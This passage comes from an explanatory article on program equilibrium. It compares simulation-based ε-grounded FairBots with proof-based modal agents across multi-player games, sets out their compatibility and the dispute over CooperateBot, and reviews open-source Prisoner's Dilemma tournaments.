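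ε-grounded FairBots also inherit weaknesses from tit for tat, which copes badly with mistakes because one accidental defection sets off a series of retaliations. If ε = 0.01 and each run of either program has a 1% chance of returning defection by mistake, two ε-grounded FairBots cooperate only about half the time, because a mistake anywhere in the chain of runs passes all the way to the real move. If both programs instead use a generous tit for tat that forgives one defection in ten, they cooperate about 92% of the time, but DefectBot's average payoff against them rises from 1.03 to about 1.3.

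The construction also applies to other two-player games, including games with more than two moves. Oesterheld suggests in the AXRP interview that a program could be slightly more cooperative than its opponent, so that the two gradually approach full cooperation. For example, in a game where each player contributes between 0 and 10 coins to a shared project, a program might contribute nothing with probability ε, and otherwise run its opponent and contribute one coin more than the opponent does, up to 10. When two such programs meet, they simulate each other until one simulation contributes nothing. Each program in the chain then contributes one coin more than the program it ran, up to the limit, so the original program contributes all 10 if the chain has at least 10 simulations. With ε = 0.01, this happens about 90% of the time. Against an opponent that contributes nothing, the program never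 gives more than one coin.

Filan points out that the strategy win-stay, lose-switch doesn't fit this form. A player using it repeats their own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected. An ε-grounded π-bot cannot do this because the simulation returns only the opponent's move, not the π-bot's own previous move. Oesterheld calls the restriction "really very restrictive". It rules out every strategy that looks back more than one move, and a program that ran extra simulations to recover the missing history might never halt.

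## How far does simulation reach beyond the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma?

An ε-grounded π-bot runs one opponent and replies to its move. In a three-player game, a program would naturally run both opponents, but the simulations then multiply. Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise runs both opponents. Each call then starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. If ε = 0.01, this is 1.98, so the average number of simulations nearly doubles at each level and reaches about 926 at the tenth.

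This process may never end. A call finishes if it cooperates outright or if both of its simulations finish, so the chance h that it finishes satisfies

h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

When ε is below 1/2, a program halts with probability ε/(1 − ε), which is only about 1% for ε = 0.01. Setting ε to 1/2 or more ensures that the programs halt, but they then cooperate at least half the time without simulating any other program. Cooper and colleagues show that the programs can run forever whenever each call starts more than one simulation on average.

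### Who defected first?

Some three-player games need only one simulation per program. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, every cooperator adds 1 to all three players' payoffs, and every defector keeps 2. Each program can pick one of its opponents at random, run it and copy its move. If player 1 always defects and ε = 0.01, the other two each defect about 98% of the time, because they copy either player 1's defection or each other's copy of it. Player 1 gains 1 by defecting but loses about 1.96 from the other players' defections.

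Cooper and colleagues constructed a game in which this doesn't work. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which adds 3 to all three players' payoffs, or defect, which adds 8 to their own payoff only. Player 1 can do nothing or fine one of them 3, which goes to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6. The table shows what player 2 gets by defecting instead.

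| | Player 3 cooperates | Player 3 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 does nothing** | 11 | 8 |
| **Player 1 fines player 2** | 8 | 5 |

Only joint punishment by players 1 and 3 brings player 2 below 6, and this requires player 1 to know whom to fine. Suppose player 1's program runs one of the other two programs at random and fines that program's player if it defects. If player 2 always defects, player 3's program detects this and almost always defects too. Player 1's program then sees a defection whichever program it runs, so it fines players 2 and 3 about half the time each. Player 2 gets 5 when fined and 11 when player 3 is fined, because player 3's fines go to player 2. The average is about 8.

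Player 1 could run one opponent more often than the other, but that protects against only one of them. Cooper and colleagues prove that player 1 can deter player 2 only if the probability of running player 2 exceeds that of running player 3 by at least 2/3, and that deterring player 3 requires the same gap in the other direction.

### A shared sequence of random numbers

Cooper and colleagues fix the depth of the simulations in advance, using a program they call a correlated ε-grounded π-bot. All programs receive the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. This count, T, is the number of earlier rounds of an imaginary repeated game that the program reconstructs. To reconstruct a round, it runs every program, including itself, on the sequence with some of the initial numbers removed. It then chooses its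 real move in response to the whole history.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.42, 0.73, 0.05. The third number is the first below 0.1, so T = 2.

1. The program runs everyone on the sequence that starts at 0.05. This number is already below ε, so the copies run nobody and make their opening moves. These moves are round 1.
2. The program runs everyone on the sequence that starts at 0.73. The copies count one number before 0.05, so they reconstruct round 1 and reply to it. Their replies are round 2.
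3. The program now has everyone's moves from both rounds and makes its real move, as if in round 3.

Each simulated program has fewer rounds to reconstruct than the program that simulates it, so the programs halt with probability 1, even if they use different values of ε. A simulated program can count the rounds before its own but has no information about whether any come after, so it cannot detect that it is being simulated.

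In the game with fines, players 2 and 3 can now submit programs that cooperate until somebody defects, then defect in every later round. Player 1's program does nothing until somebody defects, then fines the first defector. If player 2 submits DefectBot instead, the history shows player 2 defecting in round 1 and player 3 only in round 2, so player 1 knows whom to fine. With ε = 0.1, player 2 gets 11 in the 10% of cases where T is 0 and 5 otherwise, for an average of 5.6, which is less than the 6 that player 2 would get by cooperating.

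The programs duplicate a lot of work because every copy reconstructs the earlier rounds. With ε = 0.1, T averages 9. A program that reconstructs nine rounds for three players starts 262,143 simulations, but only 27 of them are different. When ε is small, the average running time is infinite, even though the programs are certain to halt. If they store and reuse each result, the average becomes finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε, provided the strategies are fast to compute.

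Cooper and colleagues prove that a program's average payoff equals its average payoff per round in the corresponding repeated game. They use this to prove a folk theorem for any number of players. With shared randomness, correlated ε-grounded π-bots can reach every feasible payoff profile that gives each player strictly more than their minimax payoff.

Tennenholtz's folk theorem also covers profiles that give a player exactly the minimax payoff. But his programs randomise independently, so they cannot reach some outcomes that the correlated programs can, such as a payoff of 1.5 for each of the two friends who prefer different venues. The friends' programs could choose the first venue in odd rounds and the second in even rounds. The shared sequence puts both programs in the same round, so the friends always meet, and if ε is small they visit each venue about half the time.

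### Private random numbers

In this setting each program also receives a second sequence of numbers, which is private to that program. Suppose player 2's program uses its private sequence to decide whether to defect. When player 1 simulates player 2, the copy uses player 1's private numbers, and when player 3 simulates player 2, the copy uses player 3's. Players 1 and 3 may therefore reconstruct different histories, with player 2 defecting in one and cooperating in the other, and either history may differ from what player 2 really does.

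Cooper and colleagues therefore hide such moves. If a simulated program reads its private numbers, the simulation returns a special symbol instead of an action, which the other programs can punish as they would a defection. No algorithm can determine in general whether a program's output depends on its private numbers, so the simulation only checks whether the program reads them. A harmless program that reads them and ignores the result can therefore be punished too.

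Punishers may themselves need private random numbers, since some punishments work only if the punished player cannot predict them. This doesn't obscure who deviated first, because the history already shows that by the time punishment begins.

The players could create the shared sequence themselves. Each would write a random sequence into their program, and the programs would add the sequences together, keeping only the fractional part of each sum. As in Fortnow's technique for sharing a coin toss, no player could change the odds alone. But a real program can hold only a finite string of random digits and would have to generate the rest from it. There would then be a longest possible history, and a program that detected it could safely defect, because its move would be real. Cooper and colleagues hope that with long strings, finding this last round would take too much computation, but they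 leave the question for later work.

### Punishing without a common coin

Without a shared random sequence, each program can still count and reconstruct rounds, but it must use its own random numbers. Cooper and colleagues call this version an uncorrelated ε-grounded π-bot. The programs end up in different rounds and may see different histories, so one may punish a defection that another has not seen.

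This matters in a game in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. Each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If at least two hire a lawyer, all three get 9, whatever the third does.
- Otherwise, if anyone defects, up to two defectors get 14 each, with lower-numbered pirates first, and everyone else gets 0.
- If one pirate hires a lawyer and nobody defects, that pirate gets 9 and the others get 10.

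With shared randomness, the pirates can submit programs that cooperate until somebody deviates and then hire lawyers. A pirate who defects gains 4 if the real move comes in that round, which has probability ε, and loses 1 if it comes later. Defecting therefore doesn't raise the pirate's expected payoff if ε is at most 1/5.

Without shared randomness, pirate 1 can submit a program that defects with probability 3/4, basing this choice on the number just after the first one below ε. The other programs remove numbers only from the start of a sequence and never reach this one. In each simulation run by pirate 2's or pirate 3's program, pirate 1 therefore defects in every round or in none, and defects with probability at most 3/4. Pirate 1's real move depends on a different sequence, so whether it defects in pirate 2's simulation, in pirate 3's simulation and in the real game are independent events.

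Even if the other two always hire a lawyer after seeing a defection, both do so with probability 9/16, which leaves pirate 1 with 9. In the remaining 7/16 of cases, pirate 1 gets 14 with probability 3/4 and 10 with probability 1/4, an average of 13. The overall average is

(9/16) · 9 + (7/16) · 13 = 10.75.

If the others punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 averages about 10.66. Pirate 1's average is above 10 in either case, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium for these programs, although Tennenholtz's theorem allows it.

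Punishments don't need to coincide if each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. Cooper and colleagues call such games additively separable, and the game with fines is one of them. If player 2 defects with probability q, it gains 5q. Each of the other two detects this with probability at least (1 − ε)q and then takes away 3. Player 2's net gain is at most

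5q − 6(1 − ε)q,

which is zero or less if ε is at most 1/6. For additively separable games in general, uncorrelated ε-grounded π-bots can reach every profile that independent strategies can produce and that gives each player strictly more than the minimax payoff.

Looking back over several rounds also helps in some two-player games. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can either keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 then returns either $4 or $2. If player 1 always sent the money and player 2 returned $4 half the time, both would get about $3 on average. Oesterheld's original ε-grounded π-bot cannot sustain this, because one $2 return isn't enough to tell whether player 2 is returning $2 too often. The new programs can follow a schedule in which player 2 is expected to return $4 in odd rounds. Player 1's program keeps the money if the latest round was odd and player 2 returned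 only $2.

### What simulation alone can do

The uncorrelated ε-grounded π-bot is only one way to use simulation. In another version of the game, where player 2 either returns $4 of the $6 or keeps it all, these bots cannot make player 2 always return the $4. If player 2 keeps everything with a small probability q, it gains $4 each time it does so. Player 1 then refuses to send the money with probability at most q, and each refusal loses player 2 only the $2 it would have kept.

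A simpler pair of programs solves this. Player 2's program always returns $4. Player 1's program runs it twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if it returns $4 both times. If player 2 instead submits a program that returns $4 with probability p, it averages

p²(6 − 4p),

which is highest at p = 1, when player 2 gets $2. With only one test, the average would be p(6 − 4p), and player 2 could get $2.25 by keeping everything a quarter of the time. Player 1 can run two tests without starting an endless chain because player 2's program runs nobody.

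Cooper and colleagues define simulationist programs to find out what any program of this kind could achieve. A simulationist program may use the other players' programs only by running them, with any choice of random numbers. The opponents it supplies for them must be either the programs the players submitted or other simulationist programs.

The last condition prevents a program from reading text indirectly. Suppose a program runs an ε-grounded FairBot against a test program that cooperates only if its opponent's code contains a certain word. The FairBot usually copies the test program's move, so its move reveals whether the FairBot's code contains the word. The definition excludes this test program, which reads text.

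The definition is recursive, but programs that don't run other programs, such as DefectBot, provide a starting point. In the AXRP interview, Filan similarly suggests calling a program impartial if it treats any two programs the same whenever they act the same towards impartial programs.

Cooper and colleagues then prove that no simulationist programs can make the pirates' mutual cooperation an equilibrium without shared randomness. They assume that the programs still halt if one player substitutes a program that halts on all the same inputs. This rules out threats to run forever after a defection. The proof works as follows:

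1. For any given random numbers, a program's simulations reach some greatest depth. A program at depth 3, for example, runs a program that runs a program that runs a program. Anything it simulates is at a smaller depth than itself.
2. Let d be the largest depth that pirate 1's program reaches or exceeds with probability at least 3/4. Pirate 1 can substitute a program that defects whenever it is at depth d or more. The other programs can notice only if they are at depth d + 1 or more.
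3. Punishing this by defecting would still leave pirate 1 with at least 3/4 of 14, which is 10.5. The others must therefore hire lawyers, and both must do so.
4. Even if pirate 3 always notices, pirate 2 must notice with probability at least 3/4, or pirate 1 gains. Pirate 2's program must therefore be at depth d + 1 or more with at least that probability.
5. Pirate 2 can now defect at depth d + 1 or more. By the same argument, pirate 1's program must be at depth d + 2 or more with probability at least 3/4. But d was the largest depth for which this was true, which is a contradiction.

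Each pirate's program would have to simulate further than the other's. Tennenholtz's programs avoid this problem because they compare texts, so both punishers always detect a deviation. Simulation therefore cannot reproduce his full folk theorem unless the programs share randomness.

It is still unknown exactly which equilibria simulationist programs can reach. Another example in the same paper shows that the depths need not follow the pattern that a constant ε produces. A government chooses between democracy and dictatorship, and 99 citizens each choose whether to pay taxes. Only tax evasion by all 99 at once can topple a dictatorship, so a government that almost always chose dictatorship would be safe unless the citizens' programs nearly always noticed. When tax evasion is rare, the penalty is so mild that the government must notice it about ten times as often as it happens. The citizens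 must therefore look further than the government at small depths, and the government further than the citizens at large ones. No choice of a constant ε for each player satisfies both requirements. Some other distributions pass the test in the negative result, but Cooper and colleagues have not shown that actual programs can use them to reach an equilibrium.

### Proof-based programs in other games

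Proof-based programs can solve the pirates' problem without shared randomness. Whether PA proves a given statement doesn't depend on random numbers, so two programs that search for the same proof either both find it or both fail, and therefore punish in the same cases.

Alex Mennen's 2017 post *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends modal agents to games with any number of players and actions. Mennen knew of no earlier work that had applied them to other games, and the reference page *Modal combat* defines the subject as a way of studying the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Since deterministic modal agents have no equilibrium in the game of matching coins, the post also lets an agent randomise, with odds that depend on what PA proves about the other players' odds. Ordinary Nash equilibria then carry over, including those in which players randomise, so every game has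 at least one equilibrium.

The players can often do better than an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Suppose some combination of independent strategies leaves somebody better off than the equilibrium does and nobody worse off. Each player submits an agent that plays its part in this combination if PA proves that all the others play theirs, and otherwise plays its Nash equilibrium strategy. By Löb's theorem, everyone plays their part, and a player who submits something else gets no more than the equilibrium payoff.

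For the pirates, hiring three lawyers is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, since no pirate can change the outcome alone. It gives each of them 9. Mennen's construction then produces this program:

```
if PA proves that both other pirates cooperate:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    hire a lawyer
```

Three copies cooperate, and each pirate gets 10. If pirate 1 instead submits a program that defects even some of the time, PA cannot prove that it cooperates, so the other two pirates hire lawyers and pirate 1 gets 9. These programs, like the original FairBot, need an unlimited proof search.

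The construction does not amount to a folk theorem, because falling back on an ordinary equilibrium can be a weaker threat than holding a player to the minimax payoff. It does not give mutual cooperation in the game with fines, because players 2 and 3 both defect in every ordinary equilibrium and get 16 between them. At least one of them therefore gets more than the 6 each would get from mutual cooperation.

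A different proof-based program can identify the culprit in that game. Let players 2 and 3 submit FairBots that each look for a proof that the other cooperates, and let player 1 submit this program:

```
if PA proves that players 2 and 3 both cooperate:
    do nothing
otherwise, if PA proves "if it is provable that both cooperate,
then player 3 cooperates":
    fine player 2
otherwise:
    fine player 3
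```

If everyone submits these programs, players 2 and 3 cooperate by Löb's theorem, and everyone gets 6. If player 2 submits a defector, player 3's FairBot also defects, but its code still guarantees the quoted statement. Player 1 therefore fines player 2, who gets 5. Now suppose player 3 submits a defector instead. If PA proved the quoted statement, it could use that statement and player 2's code to prove "if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate". By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove that both cooperate, which is false. So PA doesn't prove the quoted statement, and player 1 fines player 3.

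Proof-based programs can also share a coin toss. Mennen changes the Prisoner's Dilemma so that mutual defection pays 1 each, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets 0. Two PrudentBots still form an equilibrium with 2 each, but the players would get 5 each on average if they could toss a coin to decide who gets the 10. Player 1 can choose at random among several modal agents, each with a different pattern of moves in the low-numbered worlds. Player 2's agent can respond to the pattern, so player 1's choice acts as a shared coin toss. The pattern need not affect the final move of player 1's agent.

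This method can produce any joint distribution of actions in any game, but the result need not be an equilibrium. In the modified Prisoner's Dilemma, a player could submit DefectBot and exploit the agents that are supposed to cooperate. Mennen finds an equilibrium in which both players average 5, but it requires them to choose from an infinite list of modal agents of ever higher rank. If the agents are deterministic and their rank has an upper limit, neither player can average more than 2 in equilibrium.

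Even if the agents themselves can randomise, the modified game has no Pareto-optimal equilibrium when their rank is limited. An equilibrium is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Mennen thought it plausible that every game has a Pareto-optimal equilibrium if agents can randomise and have any rank, but left the question open.

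## What happens when the two kinds of program meet, and what does each require?

Two players who both want robust cooperation might submit different kinds of program, such as a proof-based FairBot and an ε-grounded FairBot. In his 2022 note on compatibility, Oesterheld proves that these two programs cooperate. His theorem also covers CIMCIC and a slightly altered PrudentBot. Any two of the four programs cooperate and form a program equilibrium, as long as ε is above 0 and at most 2/3. CliqueBot defects against all four because their texts differ from its own. They defect against it too, except that the ε-grounded FairBot still cooperates with probability ε.

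### A proof search meets a simulation

Let F be "the proof-based FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot" and G be "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with the proof-based FairBot". PA proves each of these lines:

| Line | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. □G → F | The proof-based FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent does |
| 2. F → G | The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's move |
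| 3. □G → G | Joins lines 1 and 2 |
| 4. G | Löb's theorem, applied to line 3 |
| 5. F | PA has proved G, so line 1 applies |

Line 2 makes this proof simpler than the one for two differently written proof-based FairBots, which each cooperate only if PA can prove that the other does. The ε-grounded FairBot responds to what its opponent does, whether or not anyone can prove it. Oesterheld says that playing against this program is like playing against a copy.

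PA also has to reason about a program that makes random choices. Oesterheld treats the random numbers as an input, an endless string of zeros and ones. If ε is 1/128, for example, the program cooperates outright when the string starts with seven zeros. G then means that the program cooperates whatever the string is. Line 2 needs only two cases: strings that start with seven zeros and strings that don't.

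The proof-based FairBot never runs its opponent, so the proof doesn't need to show that a chain of simulations ends. The ε-grounded FairBot therefore runs at most one simulation, whereas two copies of it playing each other with ε = 0.01 run 99 on average. But that one simulation includes a complete proof search, so the ε-grounded program does almost as much work as its opponent.

Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on proof length, but Critch's bounded theorem seems to cover this match. With a limit of k characters, line 3 becomes "if G has a proof of at most k characters, then G", which is the theorem's assumption. Both programs should therefore cooperate when k is large enough.

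CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem to cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot. It searches for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. This implication is line 2 with CIMCIC in place of the proof-based FairBot, and its proof follows directly from the ε-grounded FairBot's code.

Earlier papers had shown that the proof-based FairBot cooperates with CIMCIC and with PrudentBot. Oesterheld showed that CIMCIC and PrudentBot also cooperate with each other. PrudentBot first has to prove in PA+1 that CIMCIC defects against DefectBot. If CIMCIC cooperated with DefectBot, PA would prove both that CIMCIC cooperates and that it doesn't, which PA+1 rules out. Once PrudentBot's test succeeds, each program cooperates if PA proves that the other does, so the argument for two FairBots applies.

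### How strict should PrudentBot be?

The original PrudentBot does not cooperate with an ε-grounded FairBot. It requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore modifies PrudentBot to require only a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot with at least some threshold probability θ.

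An ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε, so it passes this test if θ is at most 1 − ε. Oesterheld treats θ = 1 − ε as a failure in his formal statement of the result, but as a success in his proof and final theorem. It is a success, because the test requires a probability of *at least* θ.

If the threshold θ is above 1 − ε, PrudentBot defects, and both players get the same payoffs as if PrudentBot were DefectBot. With ε = 0.1, PrudentBot averages 1.3 and its opponent 0.9. Both would get 3 if PrudentBot used a lower threshold.

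PrudentBot's author therefore has to consider which values of ε other players might choose. A threshold of 0.95 is low enough for ε = 0.01 but too high for ε = 0.1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs, 1/3 seems like a good threshold. PrudentBot then cooperates with every ε-grounded FairBot whose ε is at most 2/3 and defects against the rest. Defecting against an ε-grounded FairBot yields 1 + 3ε on average, which exceeds the 3 from mutual cooperation only when ε is above 2/3, so PrudentBot defects exactly when it gains by doing so. It still defects against CooperateBot, which never defects against DefectBot. The low threshold doesn't make PrudentBot exploitable, because its other test stays the same.

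### Code to reason about and code to run

Compatibility lets each player choose a method without knowing the other's choice, but the methods make different demands. The table compares the two FairBots.

| | Proof-based FairBot | ε-grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| **What it needs from the opponent's code** | A proof of cooperation that it can find | An answer when it runs the code |
| **Main cost** | A long search for proofs | About 1/ε nested simulations against a copy |
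| **What the players have to share** | Compatible proof systems | Nothing in two-player games, but often a random sequence in larger ones |
| **Average payoff against DefectBot** | 1 | 1 − ε |
| **Average payoff against a coin toss** | 2.5 | About 2 |

In the last row, the opponent ignores the other program's code and cooperates at random half the time. PA cannot prove that this opponent cooperates, so the proof-based FairBot defects and averages 2.5. The ε-grounded FairBot simulates the opponent and copies the result, so it cooperates about half the time. Because the simulated move is independent of the real one, this cooperation does not make the opponent more likely to cooperate, and the ε-grounded FairBot averages only about 2.

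*A failed solution to open-source game theory* favors simulation because its author finds running a program more intuitive than proving how an arbitrary program behaves, which they consider very challenging and beyond their own skills. It also notes that simulations can take a long time. A simulator doesn't need the opponent's source code if the rules let it run the opponent's program, but a proof search needs some description of the program to reason about, such as its source code.

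Players who expect proof-based opponents also have a reason to keep their own programs simple. In the AXRP interview, Filan points out that more complicated programs are harder for others to prove anything about. A program that relies on too strong a proof system, as WaitFairBot does, may also be hard for others to reason about.

Simulators that share random numbers must also agree on where the numbers come from and on the value of ε. Filan notes that the world contains many public sources of randomness, and that players would have to choose one and decide how to turn it into numbers they can compare with ε. Oesterheld accepts this drawback in order to extend simulation to more players. If the players choose different values of ε, the match no longer corresponds to an ordinary repeated game. If they use different public sequences, they are in the same position as players without shared randomness.

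The players also have to agree on when a program may use private random numbers. Oesterheld gives the example of choosing a password. If a program draws its password from the shared sequence, the others can predict it, though the threat of punishment could deter them from using the password. If the program draws the password privately, the others may punish it for hiding its move. He suggests that programs might allow private randomness in games where it does little harm.

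Filan also suggests a combined program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent does, and otherwise simulates the opponent. He says one should check whether this works with proof-based opponents, and it seems to. If the fallback is an ε-grounded FairBot, the combined program cooperates whenever its opponent does, so line 2 in the proof above still holds. CIMCIC and the proof-based FairBot therefore cooperate with it. Two copies of the combined program also cooperate with each other, by Löb's theorem. DefectBot can still exploit the combined program as much as it can exploit the ε-grounded FairBot.

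### What can anyone prove about a neural network?

Oesterheld says in the same interview that he likes the proof-based work but wonders which programs one could prove things about in practice. Large neural networks are particularly difficult because their behaviour depends on a vast number of learned values, rather than on an explicit rule like FairBot's that a proof can use. Filan gives this difficulty as one motivation for simulation, which only requires running the network.

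He replies, on behalf of the proof-based approach, that proof may stand in for something weaker, namely the good beliefs players have about each other. The hope is that a result like Löb's theorem also holds for such beliefs. Oesterheld agrees with this reading, but calls it more metaphorical and notes that it leaves some gap between the mathematics and any real application.

The reply makes the theory more relevant, but the mathematics it relies on is incomplete. Löb's theorem does not hold for beliefs that are merely probable, and Demski's probabilistic version of Payor's lemma does not yet provide a rule for how players should decide. The existing theorems therefore don't show that two neural networks with well-founded beliefs about each other would cooperate.

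Barasz and colleagues claim to have shown that a more advanced approach to decision theory is possible, not that their programs are practical. They describe the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as artificial and acknowledge that even programs with limited searches might need "intractably long computations". They suggest that governments and corporations may resemble their agents more than individual people do, but they don't think applying the results to such organisations is straightforward.

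Neural networks also cause problems for simulation. If a network takes a minute to answer, a chain of 99 simulations takes more than an hour and a half. The network must also be unable to tell the simulation from the real game.

### The dispute over CooperateBot

Both FairBots cooperate with CooperateBot, although they would get 4 instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues argue that people accept this only because they imagine CooperateBot as a trusting person, and they offer a cold virus as a counterexample.

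Suppose you have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus could mutate and make you so ill that you have to go to hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a larger outbreak, but you know that it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates whatever you do. To cooperate in return, you would have to go out and infect your friends to repay the virus for not making you sicker, and nobody would feel obliged to do that.

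Barasz and colleagues admit that the example is facetious, but they use it to make the point that almost anything can count as a CooperateBot if one imagines enough alternatives to what it does. They add that if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, it might make sense to negotiate with it.

Oesterheld's caution is about cases of the second kind, such as his scheme in which a player submits CooperateBot to test how other programs treat it. The two sides agree about the virus but disagree about how often an apparent CooperateBot is part of a test, which depends on who wrote the program.

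Oesterheld imagines a tournament in which each program receives the name of its opponent's author. If the opponent is a CooperateBot and its author has published on program equilibrium, it might well be part of some scheme. If its author knows little about the subject, it is probably a mistake, and the program should defect against it. He guesses that about 30% of tournament entries fundamentally don't work, so he would mostly try to exploit them.

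Filan considers a program that itself checks whether its opponent looks strategically designed. It would act as an ε-grounded FairBot if so, and defect otherwise. But two programmers might write this check differently, so one program might misclassify the other. Proof-based programs would also have to prove that their opponents had classified them correctly.

A simulator could try PrudentBot's test instead. Suppose it cooperates with probability ε. Otherwise, it runs its opponent against DefectBot and defects if the opponent cooperates there. If the opponent passes, the program runs it again, this time on its own code, and copies the result. This program exploits CooperateBot, but it does badly against a copy of itself. Each copy has a probability ε of cooperating with DefectBot and being mistaken for a CooperateBot. The probability p that the program cooperates with its copy satisfies

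p = ε + (1 − ε)²p,

so p = 1/(2 − ε), which is about 50% for ε = 0.01. The random cooperation that makes the programs halt also makes them fail each other's test.

Running the test twice largely solves this. If the program defects only when its opponent cooperates with DefectBot both times, copies of it cooperate with each other about 99% of the time. But a program that one could safely exploit can still pass the test. It could recognise DefectBot's text, defect against DefectBot, and cooperate with everyone else.

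The simulator needs to determine whether its opponent would still cooperate if the simulator defected. In a repeated game, a player can test this by defecting. Oesterheld suggests that a tit for tat player might do so in round 20 to see whether the opponent reacts. A program game has only one real move. The simulator could run its opponent on a version of itself that defects, but that version would have different code, and the opponent might respond to it differently. The question is easier to define if programs may run but not read each other, because the simulator could then replace its own output with "defect" whenever the opponent runs it. But those rules would also make proof-based programs impossible.

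Filan and Oesterheld also discuss a proof-based solution. The program would first look for a proof that "if this program defects, the opponent cooperates", and defect if it found one. Otherwise, it would act like CIMCIC. Oesterheld at first thought this might work, then saw a possible problem with incompleteness.

Barasz and colleagues' method of numbered worlds supports both reactions. The program defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with copies of itself, even if their wording differs, but it doesn't cooperate with FairBot. In world 0, every proof search succeeds, including the program's first, so the program defects there. PA cannot rule out that world, so it cannot prove that the program cooperates with anyone. FairBot therefore defects, and so does the program.

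### The programs in tournaments

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a tournament on LessWrong in which programs that could read each other's code played the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Entrants wrote their programs in Scheme, and each program had ten seconds to answer. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample program that ran its opponent on the code of CooperateBot.

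*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports that the top three of the 21 entries all ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. Margaret Sy's winning program defected 80% of the time and scored 39 points. The next two cooperated and defected with equal probability.

Chance played a large part in this result, because each pair of programs met only once. Three entrants submitted programs that always cooperated, yet these scored 24, 26 and 28. One reader later ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores.

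| Entrant | How the program worked | Original score | Average over 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with CooperateBot, otherwise waited and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | Imitated opponents that passed a test of their code | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected 80% of the time at random | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | Simulated opponents and tried to exploit other simulators | 34 | 34.37 |
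| rpglover64 | Chose at random with equal odds | 38 | 32.03 |
| nshepperd | Used a variation on PrudentBot | 25 | 26.55 |
| HonoreDB | Tested opponents twice against a disguised DefectBot | 23 | 26.43 |
| Three CooperateBots | Always cooperated | 24, 26, 28 | About 26.1 each |

The random programs lost their lead in the longer test, but cooperation still did poorly. Quinn's program defected against everyone except the three CooperateBots. Selbram had expected many other imitators and a lot of mutual cooperation, but Selbram's program defected in every match of the original tournament. There was little to gain from rewarding cooperation because so many opponents cooperated regardless or acted at random.

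Quinn's program cooperated with CooperateBot to fool opponents that tested how it treated CooperateBot, which is the reason Oesterheld later gave. Quinn was annoyed to meet three real CooperateBots. One of their authors chose CooperateBot for a related reason. In a trial tournament based on strategies that people had discussed beforehand, many programs tested how their opponents treated CooperateBot, and CooperateBot ranked fairly high.

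Quinn's program also took advantage of the time limit. It waited nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent that ran it more than once would exceed the limit and get 0 instead of the 1 point for mutual defection. This gained Quinn no points, but lowering a rival's score helps a player in a tournament. Several readers complained that choosing a single winner had changed the game, since players in a program game care only about their own payoffs.

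Other programs failed for simpler reasons. Nshepperd's program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran code of its own. Nshepperd had also removed a test that would have let it exploit the CooperateBots, because the test might have led other programs to defect. The lowest-scoring entry chose its move partly by searching its opponent's code for words such as "quine". None of the entrants who explained their programs in the discussion had used a proof search, so the tournament offers little evidence about how the two approaches compare.

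The ε-grounded FairBot was later tested in a tournament. Oesterheld's 2018 write-up, *Testing εGroundedFairBot in a Transparent Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament*, contains a Scheme version that uses a quine to supply its own source code.

LessWrong held a second tournament in 2014, using a repeated game. Eleven programs played matches of 100 rounds and could simulate each other before each move. Because the number of rounds was fixed in advance, a program could gain by defecting in the last one. Some programs countered this by simulating later rounds and punishing a defection before it happened. DMRB, which tied for first place, played tit for tat against opponents that used simulation and looked several moves ahead for ways to exploit those that didn't. Small errors still mattered. In *Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament*, one entrant reported a typo that had put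 the two players' moves in the wrong order in the program's simulations.

Filan took part in a later tournament on the prediction market site Manifold, where people could also bet on which program would win. Entrants wrote very short JavaScript programs, and any that ran for too long were disqualified. Many entries checked for text that signalled willingness to cooperate, although a defector could include the same text. Filan thinks such simple checks were better than nothing when there was so little room for analysis. Each person could submit up to three programs, and he realised afterwards that the best plan would have been to bet on one and have the other two cooperate only with it.

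## How did game theorists and logicians receive cooperation by proof?

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their theorems imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer, "In a word, no, not yet." They note that the exchange of source code is artificial and the computations are long. They also say the results have no direct implications for human beings, because people's ability to read each other is nothing like access to source code. In a footnote, they adapt a joke by the cartoonist Randall Munroe to suggest that the theorems at least hint at cooperation.

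Their main interest was decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. They compared program games to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which somebody has already predicted the choice a person is about to make. They also thought their results supported some of the intuitions behind Rapoport's argument for cooperation, but even there they claimed to show only what is possible, not what is practical.

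### From a workshop to a logic journal

On LessWrong, LaVictoire announced the long paper by Barasz and colleagues as one of three projects from MIRI's April 2013 workshop. The January 2014 version is on arXiv, where researchers post papers without peer review.

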